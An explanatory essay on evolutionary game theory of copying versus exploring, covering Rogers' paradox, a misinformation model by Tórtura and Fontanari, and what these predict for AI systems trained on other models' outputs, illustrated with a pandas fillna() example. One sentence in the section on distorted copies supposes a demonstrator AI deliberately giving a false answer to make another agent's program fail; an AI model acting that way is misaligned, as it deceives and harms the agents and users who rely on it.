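# Copying or exploring under distorted information: what evolutionary game theory predicts for AI systems that learn from other models' outputs

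## What does it mean to copy instead of exploring?

An agent that needs information can explore the world to find it, or copy it from another agent that seems to have it already. Biologists and anthropologists have studied this choice in animals and human cultures since at least the 1980s. Much of their work uses evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones become more common. AI systems now face a similar choice, because a growing share of what they train on and read comes from other AI systems.

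A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, is cleaning up a table of sales figures with pandas, a Python library for tabular data. It wants to fill each gap with the last value above it. For years programmers did this by calling the function fillna() with an argument named "method", and the agent needs to know whether the function still accepts that argument. It can copy another agent's answer, or it can test the call on a small table. The right answer depends on the version, because the call stops with an error in version 3.0.0, released on January 21, 2026, but still works in the version before. *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026), from pandas, lists the argument's removal among dozens of similar ones.

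Running the line is exploration, which means finding something out directly from the world by trial, measurement or test. Taking the other agent's word is copying, which means adopting what another agent says or does without testing it. The literature mostly calls exploration "individual" or "asocial" learning and copying "social learning". The agent whose answer gets copied is the demonstrator. Biologists often call it the "model", but that would be confusing in a discussion of AI models. Ground truth is whatever settles the question, in this case how the pandas installation on that machine behaves.

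Exploring takes time and computing power, and a failed attempt sometimes does damage. Copying is usually quicker and takes less computing power, but its value depends on the demonstrator. The agent can also combine the two. If the demonstrator recommends a different function, ffill(), the agent can try that one call before relying on it. Testing a copied answer against the world in this way is called checking. It is often much quicker than exploring from scratch, because the agent tries one proposed call instead of searching for one that works. Asking another agent is not checking, however confident that agent sounds, because it may have got its answer from the demonstrator or from the same web page.

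An agent that checks only for error messages can also miss problems. Version 3.0.0 changed a default setting in groupby(), the function that sorts rows into groups, and some code that relied on the old default will still run but return a different table.

### Distorted, stale and lossy copies

Suppose that in March 2026 the demonstrator tells the agent that fillna() accepts "method" in pandas 3.0.0. This was already false at the time, so the agent gets a distorted copy. The demonstrator may have guessed, or it may have deliberately given a false answer to make the agent's program fail. In *The synergy between two threats*, a game-theoretic model of people who either explore a dangerous environment or copy one another, Tórtura and Fontanari (2022) call any misleading inaccuracy "misinformation" and reserve "disinformation" for the deliberate kind. The program crashes in both cases, but the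 motive matters a good deal for deciding whom to trust next time.

A copied answer can be wrong even when the demonstrator is honest and careful. Suppose the demonstrator ran the call in December 2025, saw it work, and wrote down that fillna() accepts "method". The agent copies this word for word, and in February somebody upgrades the machine to 3.0.0. The agent now has a stale copy, which is wrong even though it was passed on faithfully. A liar may have given the agent exactly the same sentence, which is one reason why judging a copy by its wording is of limited use.

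A lossy copy preserves only part of what the demonstrator knew, even if nothing in the world has changed. In pandas 3.0.0, fillna() rejects the "method" argument, while pct_change(), which computes percentage changes from row to row, still accepts it if its value is None. A demonstrator who has worked with both functions could explain the difference. If the agent learns only that fillna() dropped the argument, it has learned something true but missed the rarer fact that pct_change() still accepts None.

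Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, distinguishes lossy copies, which degrade knowledge that is still true, from stale copies, which reproduce knowledge that no longer is. The two problems need different remedies. Copying more faithfully reduces loss, but it also passes on outdated answers intact. If an upgrade in February makes an answer outdated, a more honest demonstrator doesn't fix the problem, and someone has to run the code again.

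### How AI systems copy

Language models learn by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine their output, until they predict a large body of text well. When other models wrote some of that text, the new model copies from them. Le counts this as social learning in the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's sense, in which a learner uses its own learning mechanisms to rebuild an ability from another's behaviour.

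*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a main source of training text. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited, up from near zero before 2022, with the share rising by about 8 percentage points a year. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and estimated a much lower share, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, but more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

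Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detection program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used two programs and corrected for the pages that such programs miss or wrongly flag. Language cannot explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Neither figure measures copied knowledge. A shop owner who has a chatbot polish the page with her opening hours is still adding firsthand information to the web. Developers also select and filter pages before training, so a model's training data need not match the archive.

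Models also learn from people's demonstrations in training text, and what they copy from people goes out of date in the same way. Public code contains calls written for many versions of a library, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) attributes models' outdated suggestions to this mixture. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that language models used deprecated functions, which a library's developers have marked for removal, at rates of 25 to 38 percent across eight Python libraries.

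More recent models still have the problem. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on three Python libraries, comparing functions that had changed between versions with functions that had stayed the same. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changed functions. Telling the models which version the project used did not help, but giving them the relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Outdated knowledge explains only part of the errors. The most common error was choosing a real function from the right library that was wrong for the task.

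Distillation is deliberate copying, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The learning process can be the same as with web text, but here the developer chooses the demonstrator and can test its answers before the student trains on them. Distillation can still lose knowledge. If the teacher knows about the exception for pct_change() but none of its sampled answers mentions it, the student can't learn it from them. Le uses "lineage" for a sequence of models in which each trains partly on the output of the one before. Losses of this kind can add up along a lineage until rare knowledge disappears, a process known as model collapse.

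Agents also copy while they work, with no change to their weights. They read other agents' answers in a shared conversation, or load skill files, which are instructions written by another agent or a person for a type of task. A skill file for cleaning tables might recommend the old fillna() call, and every agent that loads the file would get the same advice. But the advice is visible in the file, and a coding agent can usually run the recommended code.

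Knowledge from training has no such label. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks up documentation or inspects the installed packages only when it recognises a gap in its own knowledge. An agent that doesn't know a function has changed therefore has no reason to check. *When LLMs Lag Behind* warns that even a model given the correct documentation may still follow what it learned in training.

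### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

Whether an agent should copy depends partly on what everyone else is doing, so game theory can be used to study the choice. Ordinary game theory studies agents who reason about each other's choices. Evolutionary game theory leaves out most of that reasoning. Each member of a population has a strategy, and researchers track which strategies become more common as the members interact.

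A strategy is a rule for behaving, such as "always run the code" or "copy if the library is unfamiliar, otherwise run the code". A rule that uses probabilities, such as copying four times out of five, is called a mixed strategy. The payoff is what an agent gets from following its strategy. In biology the relevant payoff is fitness, which *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* (McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo, 2012) defines as typically the expected number of copies of a strategy per individual in the next generation.

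The standard equation for the spread of strategies follows almost directly from that definition. Let p be the share of the population using some strategy, W the average fitness of its users, and W̄ the average fitness of the whole population. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p × W / W̄

A strategy that does 10 percent better than average grows its share by 10 percent, and one that does worse than average loses share. This rule and its continuous version for small changes are called replicator dynamics.

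Nobody has to be born or die for it to apply. Suppose agents occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen peer, and an agent whose peer earned more switches to the peer's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof that in a very large population with two strategies this produces

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(π₁ − π₂) / Δ

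where p is the share using strategy 1, π₁ and π₂ are the average payoffs of the two strategies, and Δ is the largest payoff difference the game allows. The factor p(1 − p) is the chance that the agent and its peer use different strategies in a given order, so change is fastest when the population is evenly split. The payoff difference sets the direction. The result does lean on the switching rule: if the probability of switching is not proportional to the difference in earnings, Fontanari shows, the replicator equation no longer follows.

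Agents in this derivation imitate a strategy, which could itself be the habit of exploring, whereas copying in the pandas example means adopting an answer. In the equation, if p is zero, it stays at zero, so a population that has lost its last explorer will never recover exploration by imitation alone.

Payoffs often depend on how common each strategy is, which biologists call frequency dependence. The oldest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) is R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio. Members of the rarer sex leave more descendants on average, which pushes the population towards equal numbers of males and females.

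Copying is also frequency-dependent. In McElreath and colleagues' model, an explorer always finds the right answer but is less likely to survive, while a copier avoids that risk but is right only if its randomly chosen demonstrator is. As an invented example, suppose an agent has fitness 1 without the right answer and 2 with it, and exploring reduces fitness by a fifth, leaving explorers with 1.6. If 90 percent of possible demonstrators are right, copiers average 1.9 and their share grows. But in a changing world, more copiers means fewer agents with recently tested answers. Once only 30 percent of demonstrators are right, copiers average 1.3 and the explorers' share grows.

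Copying and exploring do equally well when 60 percent of demonstrators are right, and at that point the shares of copiers and explorers stop changing. Such a state is called an equilibrium. This one is stable because a few extra copiers would make the available answers less accurate, which would reduce the number of copiers again. An unstable equilibrium lasts only until something disturbs it, such as a rare new strategy that does better than the established one and spreads, or "invades".

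A state can be stable even if it leaves the agents badly off. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each can write up its test results for the other. Everyone starts from a payoff of 2. Writing lowers the writer's payoff by 1, and receiving a write-up raises the recipient's by 3. Two writers get 4 each and two non-writers get 2 each, but when a non-writer meets a writer, the non-writer gets 5 and the writer gets 1. If 90 percent of agents start as writers, writers average 3.7, non-writers average 4.7, and the population averages 3.8, so the writers' share in the next generation is 0.9 × 3.7 / 3.8, or about 88 percent. The share keeps falling because non-writers average 1 more than writers whatever the mix. The population moves towards a state where nobody writes and everyone gets 2, half of what they would get if everyone wrote. That state is stable because a lone writer would get only 1.

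This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which each player's better choice leads to a worse result for everyone. A similar problem, Rogers' paradox, arises in populations of explorers and copiers. Copying takes less effort than exploring, so it spreads until the population does no better than one that never copies.

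## When does copying unreliable information beat exploring?

Copying can spread only if it helps at least some of the time, and it isn't obvious that it does when demonstrators make mistakes or lie. Tórtura and Fontanari built their model to find out how unreliable demonstrators can be before people do better by ignoring them. In the model, everyone in a population needs to estimate a number, and their chance of dying rises with their error. The model doesn't include a virus, although the paper's full title mentions Covid-19, a hazard that most people had to judge partly from what others told them. The model is simple enough to solve exactly for a very large population.

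### The rules of a generation

Every agent needs an estimate of the same fixed quantity. If x is the difference between its estimate and the true value, the agent survives with probability

S = exp(−x²/2)

A perfect estimate guarantees survival. The chance of survival falls to 61 percent at an error of 1, 14 percent at 2, and about 1 percent at 3.

The agent explores with probability 1 − w. It then draws its estimate from a bell curve centred on the true value, with variance v. This variance is the hazard of the environment. When it is larger, explorers' estimates tend to be further from the true value. At v = 1, about a third of explorers are off by more than 1.

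With probability w, the agent copies the estimate of a random survivor of the previous generation, called the demonstrator. Usually the demonstrator shows its actual estimate, and the copier gets the same chance of survival that the demonstrator had. But with probability γ, the demonstrator shows a distorted version, which multiplies that chance by a random factor drawn uniformly between 1 − η and 1, so distortion never improves the copier's chance. For example, if the demonstrator had a 90 percent chance and the factor is 0.7, the copier has a 63 percent chance.

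The agents then survive or die according to their estimates, and the survivors reproduce until the population returns to its previous size. The offspring inherit no estimate, so each must explore or copy. A copier that survives with a distorted estimate can then become a demonstrator and unknowingly pass that estimate on.

Everyone in the population has the same w. Tórtura and Fontanari look for the w that gives the highest average survival once the population has settled down.

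### How much distortion a copier can bear

If nobody copies, average survival is the average of S over the explorers' bell curve. That works out to

1/√(1 + v)

which is 0.707 at v = 1, so about three explorers in ten die.

Now put a single copier into this population. Its demonstrator is somebody who survived, and survivors are not a fair sample of explorers. Someone who was off by 2 probably died, while someone who was off by 0.2 almost certainly lived. Multiplying the explorers' bell curve, exp(−x²/2v), by the chance of survival, exp(−x²/2), gives a narrower bell curve with variance v/(1 + v) in place of v. At v = 1 the variance halves. An undistorted copy of a survivor's estimate therefore gives a survival chance of

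1/√(1 + v/(1 + v)) = √((1 + v)/(1 + 2v))

or 0.816 at v = 1. The copier beats the explorers by 11 percentage points while knowing nothing about the demonstrator except that it is alive.

Distortion eats into this advantage. A distorted copy costs η/2 of the survival chance on average, and a share γ of copies are distorted ones, so the copier's chance shrinks by an average factor of 1 − γη/2. Copying still beats exploring if

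1 − γη/2 > √(1 + 2v)/(1 + v)

A survivor's estimate has already passed a test that a newly explored one has not, and copying beats exploring as long as this advantage is larger than the average distortion. Raising w slightly above zero improves the survival of the whole population if, and only if, the same condition holds.

At v = 1 the right-hand side is 0.866, so copying can bear an average loss of 0.134. If half of all demonstrators distort, the critical η is 0.536. Below that a little copying helps, and above it a little copying hurts. The tolerable loss depends heavily on the hazard:

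| Hazard v | Survival of an explorer | Survival with an undistorted copy | Average loss (γη/2) that copying can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.866 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.816 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.775 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.745 | 0.400 |
| 6.46 | 0.366 | 0.732 | 0.500 |

When the hazard is low (v = 0.1), nearly everyone survives, so survival is weak evidence that a demonstrator chose correctly, and an average distortion of half a percent is enough to make copying worse than exploring. As v grows, explorers do steadily worse, but an undistorted copier's chance of survival levels off and never falls below 0.707, because a deadlier environment also kills more of the demonstrators who chose wrongly.

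The last row marks the hazard above which pure exploration is never the best strategy, v = 3 + 2√3, or about 6.46. This value comes from setting the threshold equal to one half, the largest average loss possible under the rules, which occurs when every demonstrator distorts (γ = 1) and a distortion can remove all of an estimate's value (η = 1). Above that hazard, a little copying always helps, even in a population where nobody ever shows a true estimate. Nearly two in three explorers die at that point, and a survivor's estimate is so much better than a new one that a copier can lose half of that estimate's value and still break even.

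I would not carry the figure of 6.46 outside the model.

This result depends on the assumptions that the harm from a distortion is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and η, and that η stays the same as the hazard grows. But a false report about a minefield usually does more harm than one about a meadow, and a demonstrator who wanted the copier dead would always choose the most harmful lie available. In such cases, the average loss could easily exceed one half.

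### Following an estimate back to its explorer

Once copying is common, most demonstrators are copiers themselves, and the calculation for a single copier no longer covers them. Every estimate began with someone's exploration, however many times it has been copied since, so Tórtura and Fontanari trace each one back to the ancestor who explored.

Take an estimate that an explorer made k generations ago and that reached its present holder through k copies. If it was good for a survival chance of S₀ and nobody distorted it, the chance that it carried its k earlier holders through and now carries the present one is S₀ multiplied by itself k + 1 times. A distortion at the first copy lowers the odds in all k later tests, a distortion at the next copy lowers them in k − 1 tests, and one at the last copy matters only once. Averaging over explorers and distortions gives

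A_k = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_k / √(1 + (k + 1)v)

where F_m is the average of the distortion factor raised to the power m:

F_m = 1 − γ + γ[1 − (1 − η)^(m+1)] / [(m + 1)η]

For m = 1 this is the familiar 1 − γη/2. The average survival s of a settled population then satisfies

s = (1 − w)(A₀ + wA₁/s + w²A₂/s² + …)

The A_k term covers agents whose estimate has been copied k times. The divisions by s arise because copiers choose only among survivors, so estimates that keep their holders alive make up a larger share of those the next generation can copy. When w = 0, only A₀ remains, which equals the explorers' 1/√(1 + v). When w is very small, only the first two terms matter, and they reproduce the threshold for a small amount of copying.

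For larger w, the equation is easiest to solve numerically. Suppose v = 1, half of all demonstrators distort, and a distortion reduces the survival chance by at most a fifth (γ = 0.5, η = 0.2). Always exploring gives 0.707 and always copying gives 0.5, but copying about two-thirds of the time gives the maximum, 0.746. Any w from a half to four-fifths comes within a percentage point of that maximum.

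The copy-only figure of 0.5 comes from a simple rule. If everyone copies and the population is infinitely large, average survival approaches

1 − γ

Suppose the first generation explores at v = 1 and every later generation copies, with rare but potentially fatal distortion (γ = 0.1, η = 1). Survival is 0.707 in the first generation, 0.776 in the second, 0.808 in the third, and 0.870 after ten rounds of copying. It rises because bad estimates disappear when the agents who hold them die. It approaches 0.9 rather than 1 because distortion spoils a tenth of the copies in every generation.

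The cost η no longer appears, so a copy-only population does no better in the long run with mild distortions than with severe ones. This is because a mild distortion does less damage per generation but persists for more generations. Haldane's principle is a closely related result in population genetics about harmful mutations. As *Mutation-Selection Balance* states it, if the fittest type persists and other types never mutate back into it, the gap between its fitness and the population's average equals the rate at which it mutates, whatever the fitness of the mutants.

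### Which strategy is best where

For a fixed hazard, a phase diagram shows which w is best for each combination of the frequency of distortion, γ, and the harm it does, η. Exploring only is best in one region of the diagram, copying only is best in another, and a mixture is best in a third.

At v = 1, exploring wins only in the corner of the map where distortion is both frequent and harmful, which covers a little over a third of the map. Most of the corner's border is the curve γη = 0.268, the threshold from the table. But when distortions can do nearly the maximum harm, the border is at γ = 0.293, where copying only (1 − γ) and exploring only (0.707) give the same survival.

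At that part of the border, the best w jumps from 0 to 1. With η = 1, this happens as γ falls past 0.293. At γ = 0.29, exploring only gives 0.707, copying only gives 0.710, and copying half the time gives 0.703. Estimates that are only one or two copies old have already run the risk of distortion but have passed few survival tests, so a modest amount of copying does more harm than good. A population that tried a little copying and measured the result would wrongly conclude that it should stop.

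Copying without exploring is best when distortion is rare but severe. The choice there is between long chains of copies and short ones, which require some agents to explore in every generation. The loss per round of copying is about γ in a long chain, whatever the value of η, and about γη/2 in a short chain. If η is small, short chains therefore lose far less. If η is close to 1, they avoid only about half the loss, and estimates in long chains have passed many more tests.

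The recursion gives the exact condition. For large k, A_k shrinks like (1 − γ)^k multiplied by k to the power γ/((1 − γ)η) − 1/2. Copying always does better than copying almost always only if that power is negative, which means

η > 2γ/(1 − γ)

Copying alone is best only if η exceeds 0.22 when one demonstrator in ten distorts, or 0.5 when one in five does. Since η cannot be greater than 1, copying alone is never best when a third or more of demonstrators distort, no matter how dangerous the world is.

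Changing the hazard mostly moves the border of the explore-only region. At v = 0.1, exploring only is best on nearly the whole map, and by v = 6.46 the region has vanished. Tórtura and Fontanari call the explore-only outcome a "doomsday scenario" because distortion has removed the reason to share information. Agents in this region don't do especially badly, since exploring only is best mainly in fairly safe environments. But they could do better with honest demonstrators, when survival in an infinite population would approach 100 percent at any hazard.

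### Survival as a filter

Copying's only advantage in this model is that demonstrators have survived, which filters the estimates available to copy. Exploring has no added drawback beyond the risk of being wrong. If dead agents' estimates were as easy to copy as anyone else's, an undistorted copy would be exactly as useful as an explorer's own estimate, and any distortion would make it less useful.

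*When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) compares populations with and without the filter. Agents can live for many steps but learn only once, when young, by exploring or by copying adults. In these runs, exploring finds the right behaviour half the time. The world changes with a probability of 1 percent per step, and every change makes all existing behaviour wrong. In the version with the filter, the right behaviour raises the chance of surviving a step from 85 to 93 percent. In the version without it, the right behaviour raises fertility but has no effect on survival. Deffner and McElreath chose the numbers so that both populations grew at about the same rate.

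When knowledge affected survival, copiers made up 98 percent of the population on average, against 38 percent when it affected only fertility. The filter also changed how much the population knew. Among explorers alone, the share with the right behaviour levelled off at about half, as it did in the mixed population without the filter. With both copying and the filter, that share kept climbing between changes until everyone had the right behaviour. But the population took longer to recover after a change because so few agents were exploring, and the extra copying did not make it grow any faster.

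The comparison is good evidence that the filter matters in its own right, because copying works the same way in both versions. It also shows that the filter can keep working when a faithful copy can go stale, which never happens in Tórtura and Fontanari's model because their true value never moves. A changing world does limit it. Older adults have passed more survival tests, but they have also had more time to fall behind. In a population of roughly constant size, Deffner and McElreath show, older adults are more often right than younger ones only if

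p < 1 − u/(1 − σ)

where p is the share of young agents who learn the right behaviour, u is the chance that the world changes in a given step, and σ is the survival rate of those who are wrong divided by that of those who are right. With the survival rates above and u = 0.01, the limit for p is about 0.88.

In their simulations, a strong preference for copying older agents evolved when three in ten copying attempts failed, but not when copying was perfect. With perfect copying in a stable world, nearly everyone was already right, so it hardly mattered whom one copied. Unreliable copying therefore makes it more useful to know how many tests a demonstrator has passed.

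Survival also filters out bad estimates more effectively when the estimates vary more, as they do in Tórtura and Fontanari's model when v is larger. Maisonneuve and Lehmann (2026), in *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge*, found a similar effect in a model where knowledge can grow over generations. Their agents cannot tell who knows more, but those who happen to learn a lot by exploring are more likely to live long enough to be copied. When luck plays a larger role in exploring, the population accumulates more knowledge and its members evolve to spend more time copying. The effect weakens when knowledge goes out of date quickly.

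In the explore-or-copy model, a larger v makes the average explorer worse off, whereas Maisonneuve and Lehmann's explorers learn the same amount on average and differ only in how lucky they are. Their result therefore isolates the sorting effect from the danger of exploring.

They also show that survival is a sign of knowledge only when that knowledge helps agents survive. If it raises only fertility, parents are more likely to have it, but survivors in general are not. Agents in that version evolve to spend more time copying their parents as luck becomes more important, but no more time copying other adults. Maisonneuve and Lehmann cite interviews in which Aka foragers said they had learned 86 percent of what they knew about infant care from their parents, compared with 81 percent for knowledge of all kinds. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it is small and therefore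 weak evidence.

The outputs of AI systems do not necessarily pass through a similar filter, because a wrong answer on a web page stays there regardless of what happened to those who believed it.

### Do animals copy more when exploring is dangerous?

According to the table, agents should tolerate worse demonstrators as exploring becomes more dangerous. The costly information hypothesis in biology is similar, and some experiments support it. European minnows choosing a feeding patch rely more on other fish when a dummy predator is nearby, even if they have reliable information of their own.

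A recent experiment on the evolution of copying had the opposite result. *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) tested fish whose ancestors had lived with a predator for three generations, with only about 19 percent surviving each round to breed. The ancestors of the control fish could see and smell a predator but were safe from it. The 50 females in the test had never met a predator. Each watched a video of another guppy taking food from under a blue or a black disc, then chose a disc. For about half of them, the demonstrator had picked the wrong colour.

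Among the 38 fish that learned the task, controls with a wrong demonstrator needed 1.8 times as many trials as controls with a right one. In the lines bred from survivors of predation, whether the demonstrator was right or wrong made no reliable difference. Vila-Pouca and colleagues had predicted that these lines would rely on the demonstrator more than the controls would.

This is only weak evidence against the threshold. The fish chose discs in a safe tank, where the inequality also implies that they should not trust a doubtful demonstrator, and each group had only eight to eleven learners. The groups did not differ reliably on the first trial, the only one in which a fish had no information except the video. The experiment does provide evidence against the idea that a dangerous past leads to a general habit of copying.

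The equations also leave out the chance to correct a copied mistake. A guppy that pushed the wrong disc found out at once and could try the other, and Vila-Pouca and colleagues suggest that the predation lines may simply have been quicker to drop false information. Tórtura and Fontanari's agents die from a bad copied estimate before they can replace it.

### What happens in a finite population

The value 1 − γ for copying holds only for an infinitely large population, which always contains estimates arbitrarily close to the truth. Any finite population that only copies eventually dies out. It has a single best estimate, which it can lose in any generation if all the holders die or if every copier who picks them gets a distorted version. The lost estimate never comes back, because distortion never improves an estimate and nobody explores. The population then relies on the next-best estimate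 until it loses that one too. Survival falls with each loss until a generation leaves no survivors.

Geneticists call this process Muller's ratchet, after Hermann Muller, who proposed it as a reason why sex evolved. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) explains that individuals free of harmful mutations inevitably disappear from a finite asexual population, after a time that depends crucially on how many of them there are. Sex can stop the ratchet by combining the undamaged parts of two genomes. Exploration can do the same in the copying model because it is the only source of estimates that nobody has had the chance to distort.

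A finite population of explorers can also die out if all of them happen to be badly wrong in the same generation. For 100 explorers at v = 1, the chance of this is about 1 in 10⁵³ per generation. More importantly, their survival has no downward trend, unlike that of copiers.

The copy-only region of the map describes a limit that no real population can maintain permanently, so it is best read as meaning that w should be high there but below 1. In a population of a thousand, w = 0.99 still leaves about ten explorers in each generation.

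### What is best for the population need not evolve

Tórtura and Fontanari's map shows which value of w would be best if everyone had to use the same one. Natural selection need not lead to that value, just as it does not lead to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Two years later the same researchers let w, the probability of copying, vary. *Credulidade completa e erosão da confiança em um modelo de informação enganosa* (Fontanari and Tórtura, 2024) summarises simulations in which each agent has its own w and passes it on to its offspring. The populations converged on a w that was not necessarily the best one for survival on the original map. Always copying still won in dangerous environments where distortion was rare enough, and always exploring still won in safe environments with a lot of distortion.

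The equations suggest why the individual's interests and the population's differ in the middle of the map. In a population of explorers, a rare copier has an advantage under exactly the condition that makes a little copying good for everyone, so the two interests agree at first. They conflict once copying is common. In the earlier example with v = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the population does best at a w of about 0.67. At that point copiers survive with a probability of about 0.765 and explorers with 0.707, so an agent still gains by copying more than its neighbours.

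If copiers choose their demonstrators at random, w should therefore rise until copiers lose their advantage, at about 0.93. By then the average estimate has been distorted so many times that a copier survives with a probability of 0.707, the same as an explorer. The average survival probability for the whole population is also 0.707, the same as if nobody had copied.

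## Why can copying spread without making anyone better off?

In the explore-or-copy model, agents who set their own w can end up copying so much that the whole benefit disappears. The same thing happens in an older, much simpler model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in which nobody lies or makes mistakes and a copy is wrong only if the world has changed since somebody explored it.

Some sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, argued that if culture tended to lower human fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for it. Many people concluded that culture must raise fitness on average. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) tests this reasoning on an imaginary species, the snerdwump, which has only a rudimentary form of culture. If the reasoning fails for snerdwumps, it does not hold for evolution in general.

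### Explorers and copiers in a changing world

Every agent needs the answer to the same question. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. The right answer changes with probability u from one generation to the next. Explorers always find the current answer, but exploring subtracts c from their payoff, so they get 1 − c. Copiers adopt the answer of a random member of the previous generation, with nothing subtracted.

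This is Le's restatement of the model. In Rogers's original, the world had only two possible states, so an outdated answer could be right by luck, but the share of explorers is the same in both versions.

Let L be the share of explorers and a the share of copiers who are right. With probability L, a copier's demonstrator was an explorer, who had the right answer at the time. With probability 1 − L, the demonstrator was itself a copier and was right with probability a. In both cases the copy is still good only if the world has not changed since, which has probability 1 − u. In a settled population, therefore,

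a = (1 − u)[L + (1 − L)a]

and solving for a gives

a = (1 − u)L / [1 − (1 − u)(1 − L)]

Suppose u = 0.05 and c = 0.3. Explorers earn 0.70 whatever the others do. A lone copier among explorers earns 0.95, because its answer is wrong only if the world has just changed. Copying therefore spreads. But as it does, more of the demonstrators are copiers themselves, and the answers being copied get older.

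| Share of explorers (L) | Average payoff of copiers (a) | Average payoff of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 (a lone copier) | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Copying stops spreading when copiers earn no more than explorers. Setting a equal to 1 − c and solving for L gives

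L = u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)]

or about 0.12 in the example. The other 88 percent copy. Each of them saves the 0.3 that exploring would have cost, but three in ten of their answers are wrong, which costs them 0.3 on average. Everyone earns 0.70, exactly what they would earn if nobody had ever copied. This is Rogers' paradox.

The population was better off on the way there. With 38 percent explorers, its average payoff was at its maximum of 0.81. Copying keeps spreading past that point because copiers earn 0.88 there, while explorers still earn 0.70. An explorer's answer helps everyone who later copies it, directly or through others, but the explorer gets no share of that benefit.

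Slower change doesn't raise the final payoff. At u = 0.01, the share of explorers falls to about 2 percent, and everyone still earns 0.70. If c, the payoff lost by exploring, falls to 0.1 while u stays at 0.05, everyone earns 0.90 and nearly half the population explores. If c is less than u, copying never spreads, because even a lone copier earns less than the explorers around it.

Copying can make a population better off if the world never changes. *Model 18*, a tutorial that builds Rogers' model step by step, shows this by simulating 10,000 agents in a version where exploring finds the right answer only half the time. When the world changes in one generation out of ten, copiers fluctuate around 80 percent of the population. A change makes all their answers wrong at once, so their payoff swings above and below that of the explorers, but the population does no better on average than explorers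 alone. When the world never changes, copiers take over almost completely and get a higher payoff than explorers, because a permanent answer has to be found only once.

The gain can also last a long time if change is slow. At u = 0.001, a population that had all its answers right and then stopped exploring would still have 70 percent of them right 350 generations later. The equilibrium gives the long-run payoff, which the population may take a very long time to reach.

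The paradox can arise even when exploring uses few resources. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* uses a game in which agents look for good options among many whose quality keeps changing. In this game, copiers have an advantage only if looking at other agents' finds is more likely to turn up a good option than searching alone. Copiers then do well while they are rare, but their payoff falls towards zero as they replace the explorers.

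Rogers made a similar point with a graph of payoffs against the share of copiers in the population. Explorers' payoff is a horizontal line because it doesn't depend on what others do. Copiers' payoff starts above that line if copying takes little enough effort and the world changes slowly enough. It ends below the line because nobody observes the world directly once everyone copies. Any steadily falling curve between those two points crosses the line, and at the crossing everyone earns what they would if nobody copied.

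In Rogers' model, explorers make no errors and copiers copy perfectly, so copiers go wrong only by using answers that are out of date. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* explains the copiers' failure differently: imitation amplifies errors until they drown out the signal. Such distortion can ruin a group's judgement, but Rogers' result doesn't depend on it.

Rogers still thought that human culture had plainly helped people to settle far outside the habitats of their primate ancestors, and that something missing from his model must explain why. He also expected the balance between copying and exploring to depend on the kind of knowledge. Hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and slow to go out of date, so people should mostly copy them, but the best choice of food may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide.

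### Producers, scroungers and traders

Biologists had already described a similar situation in flocks of birds. Some birds, called producers, search for food, and others, called scroungers, follow them and eat what the producers find. C. J. Barnard and R. M. Sibly published a model of this in 1981 and applied it to captive house sparrows. *Model 18* uses the same terms, describing explorers as information producers and copiers as information scroungers.

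Comparing copiers to sparrows that eat seed another sparrow found is slightly misleading, because those sparrows leave less for the finder, whereas a copier takes nothing from the explorer it copies. In Rogers' model, explorers earn 0.70 however many copiers there are. The copiers harm each other, because each agent that gives up exploring makes the next generation's demonstrators less reliable.

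Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, also write about information producers and scroungers, but found that a mixed population can do better than one made up only of explorers. In their simulations, randomly paired buyers and sellers name prices between 0 and 50, and they trade if the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks. In one run, all the buyers learned for themselves while some sellers copied their most successful neighbour, and the price settled at about 27 instead of the even split of 25.

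This is consistent with Rogers's model. The sellers gained by taking a larger share of each deal from the buyers, and Rogers's agents have no other population to bargain with. Jost and Li's copiers also chose successful individuals to copy, whereas Rogers's choose at random.

Eight years before Rogers' article, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, described a closer parallel in financial markets. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about a risky asset's future return or just look at its price. Informed traders buy more when the news is good, which pushes the price up and reveals some of their information to everyone else. Traders switch between the two groups until both have the same expected utility, after counting the cost of the information.

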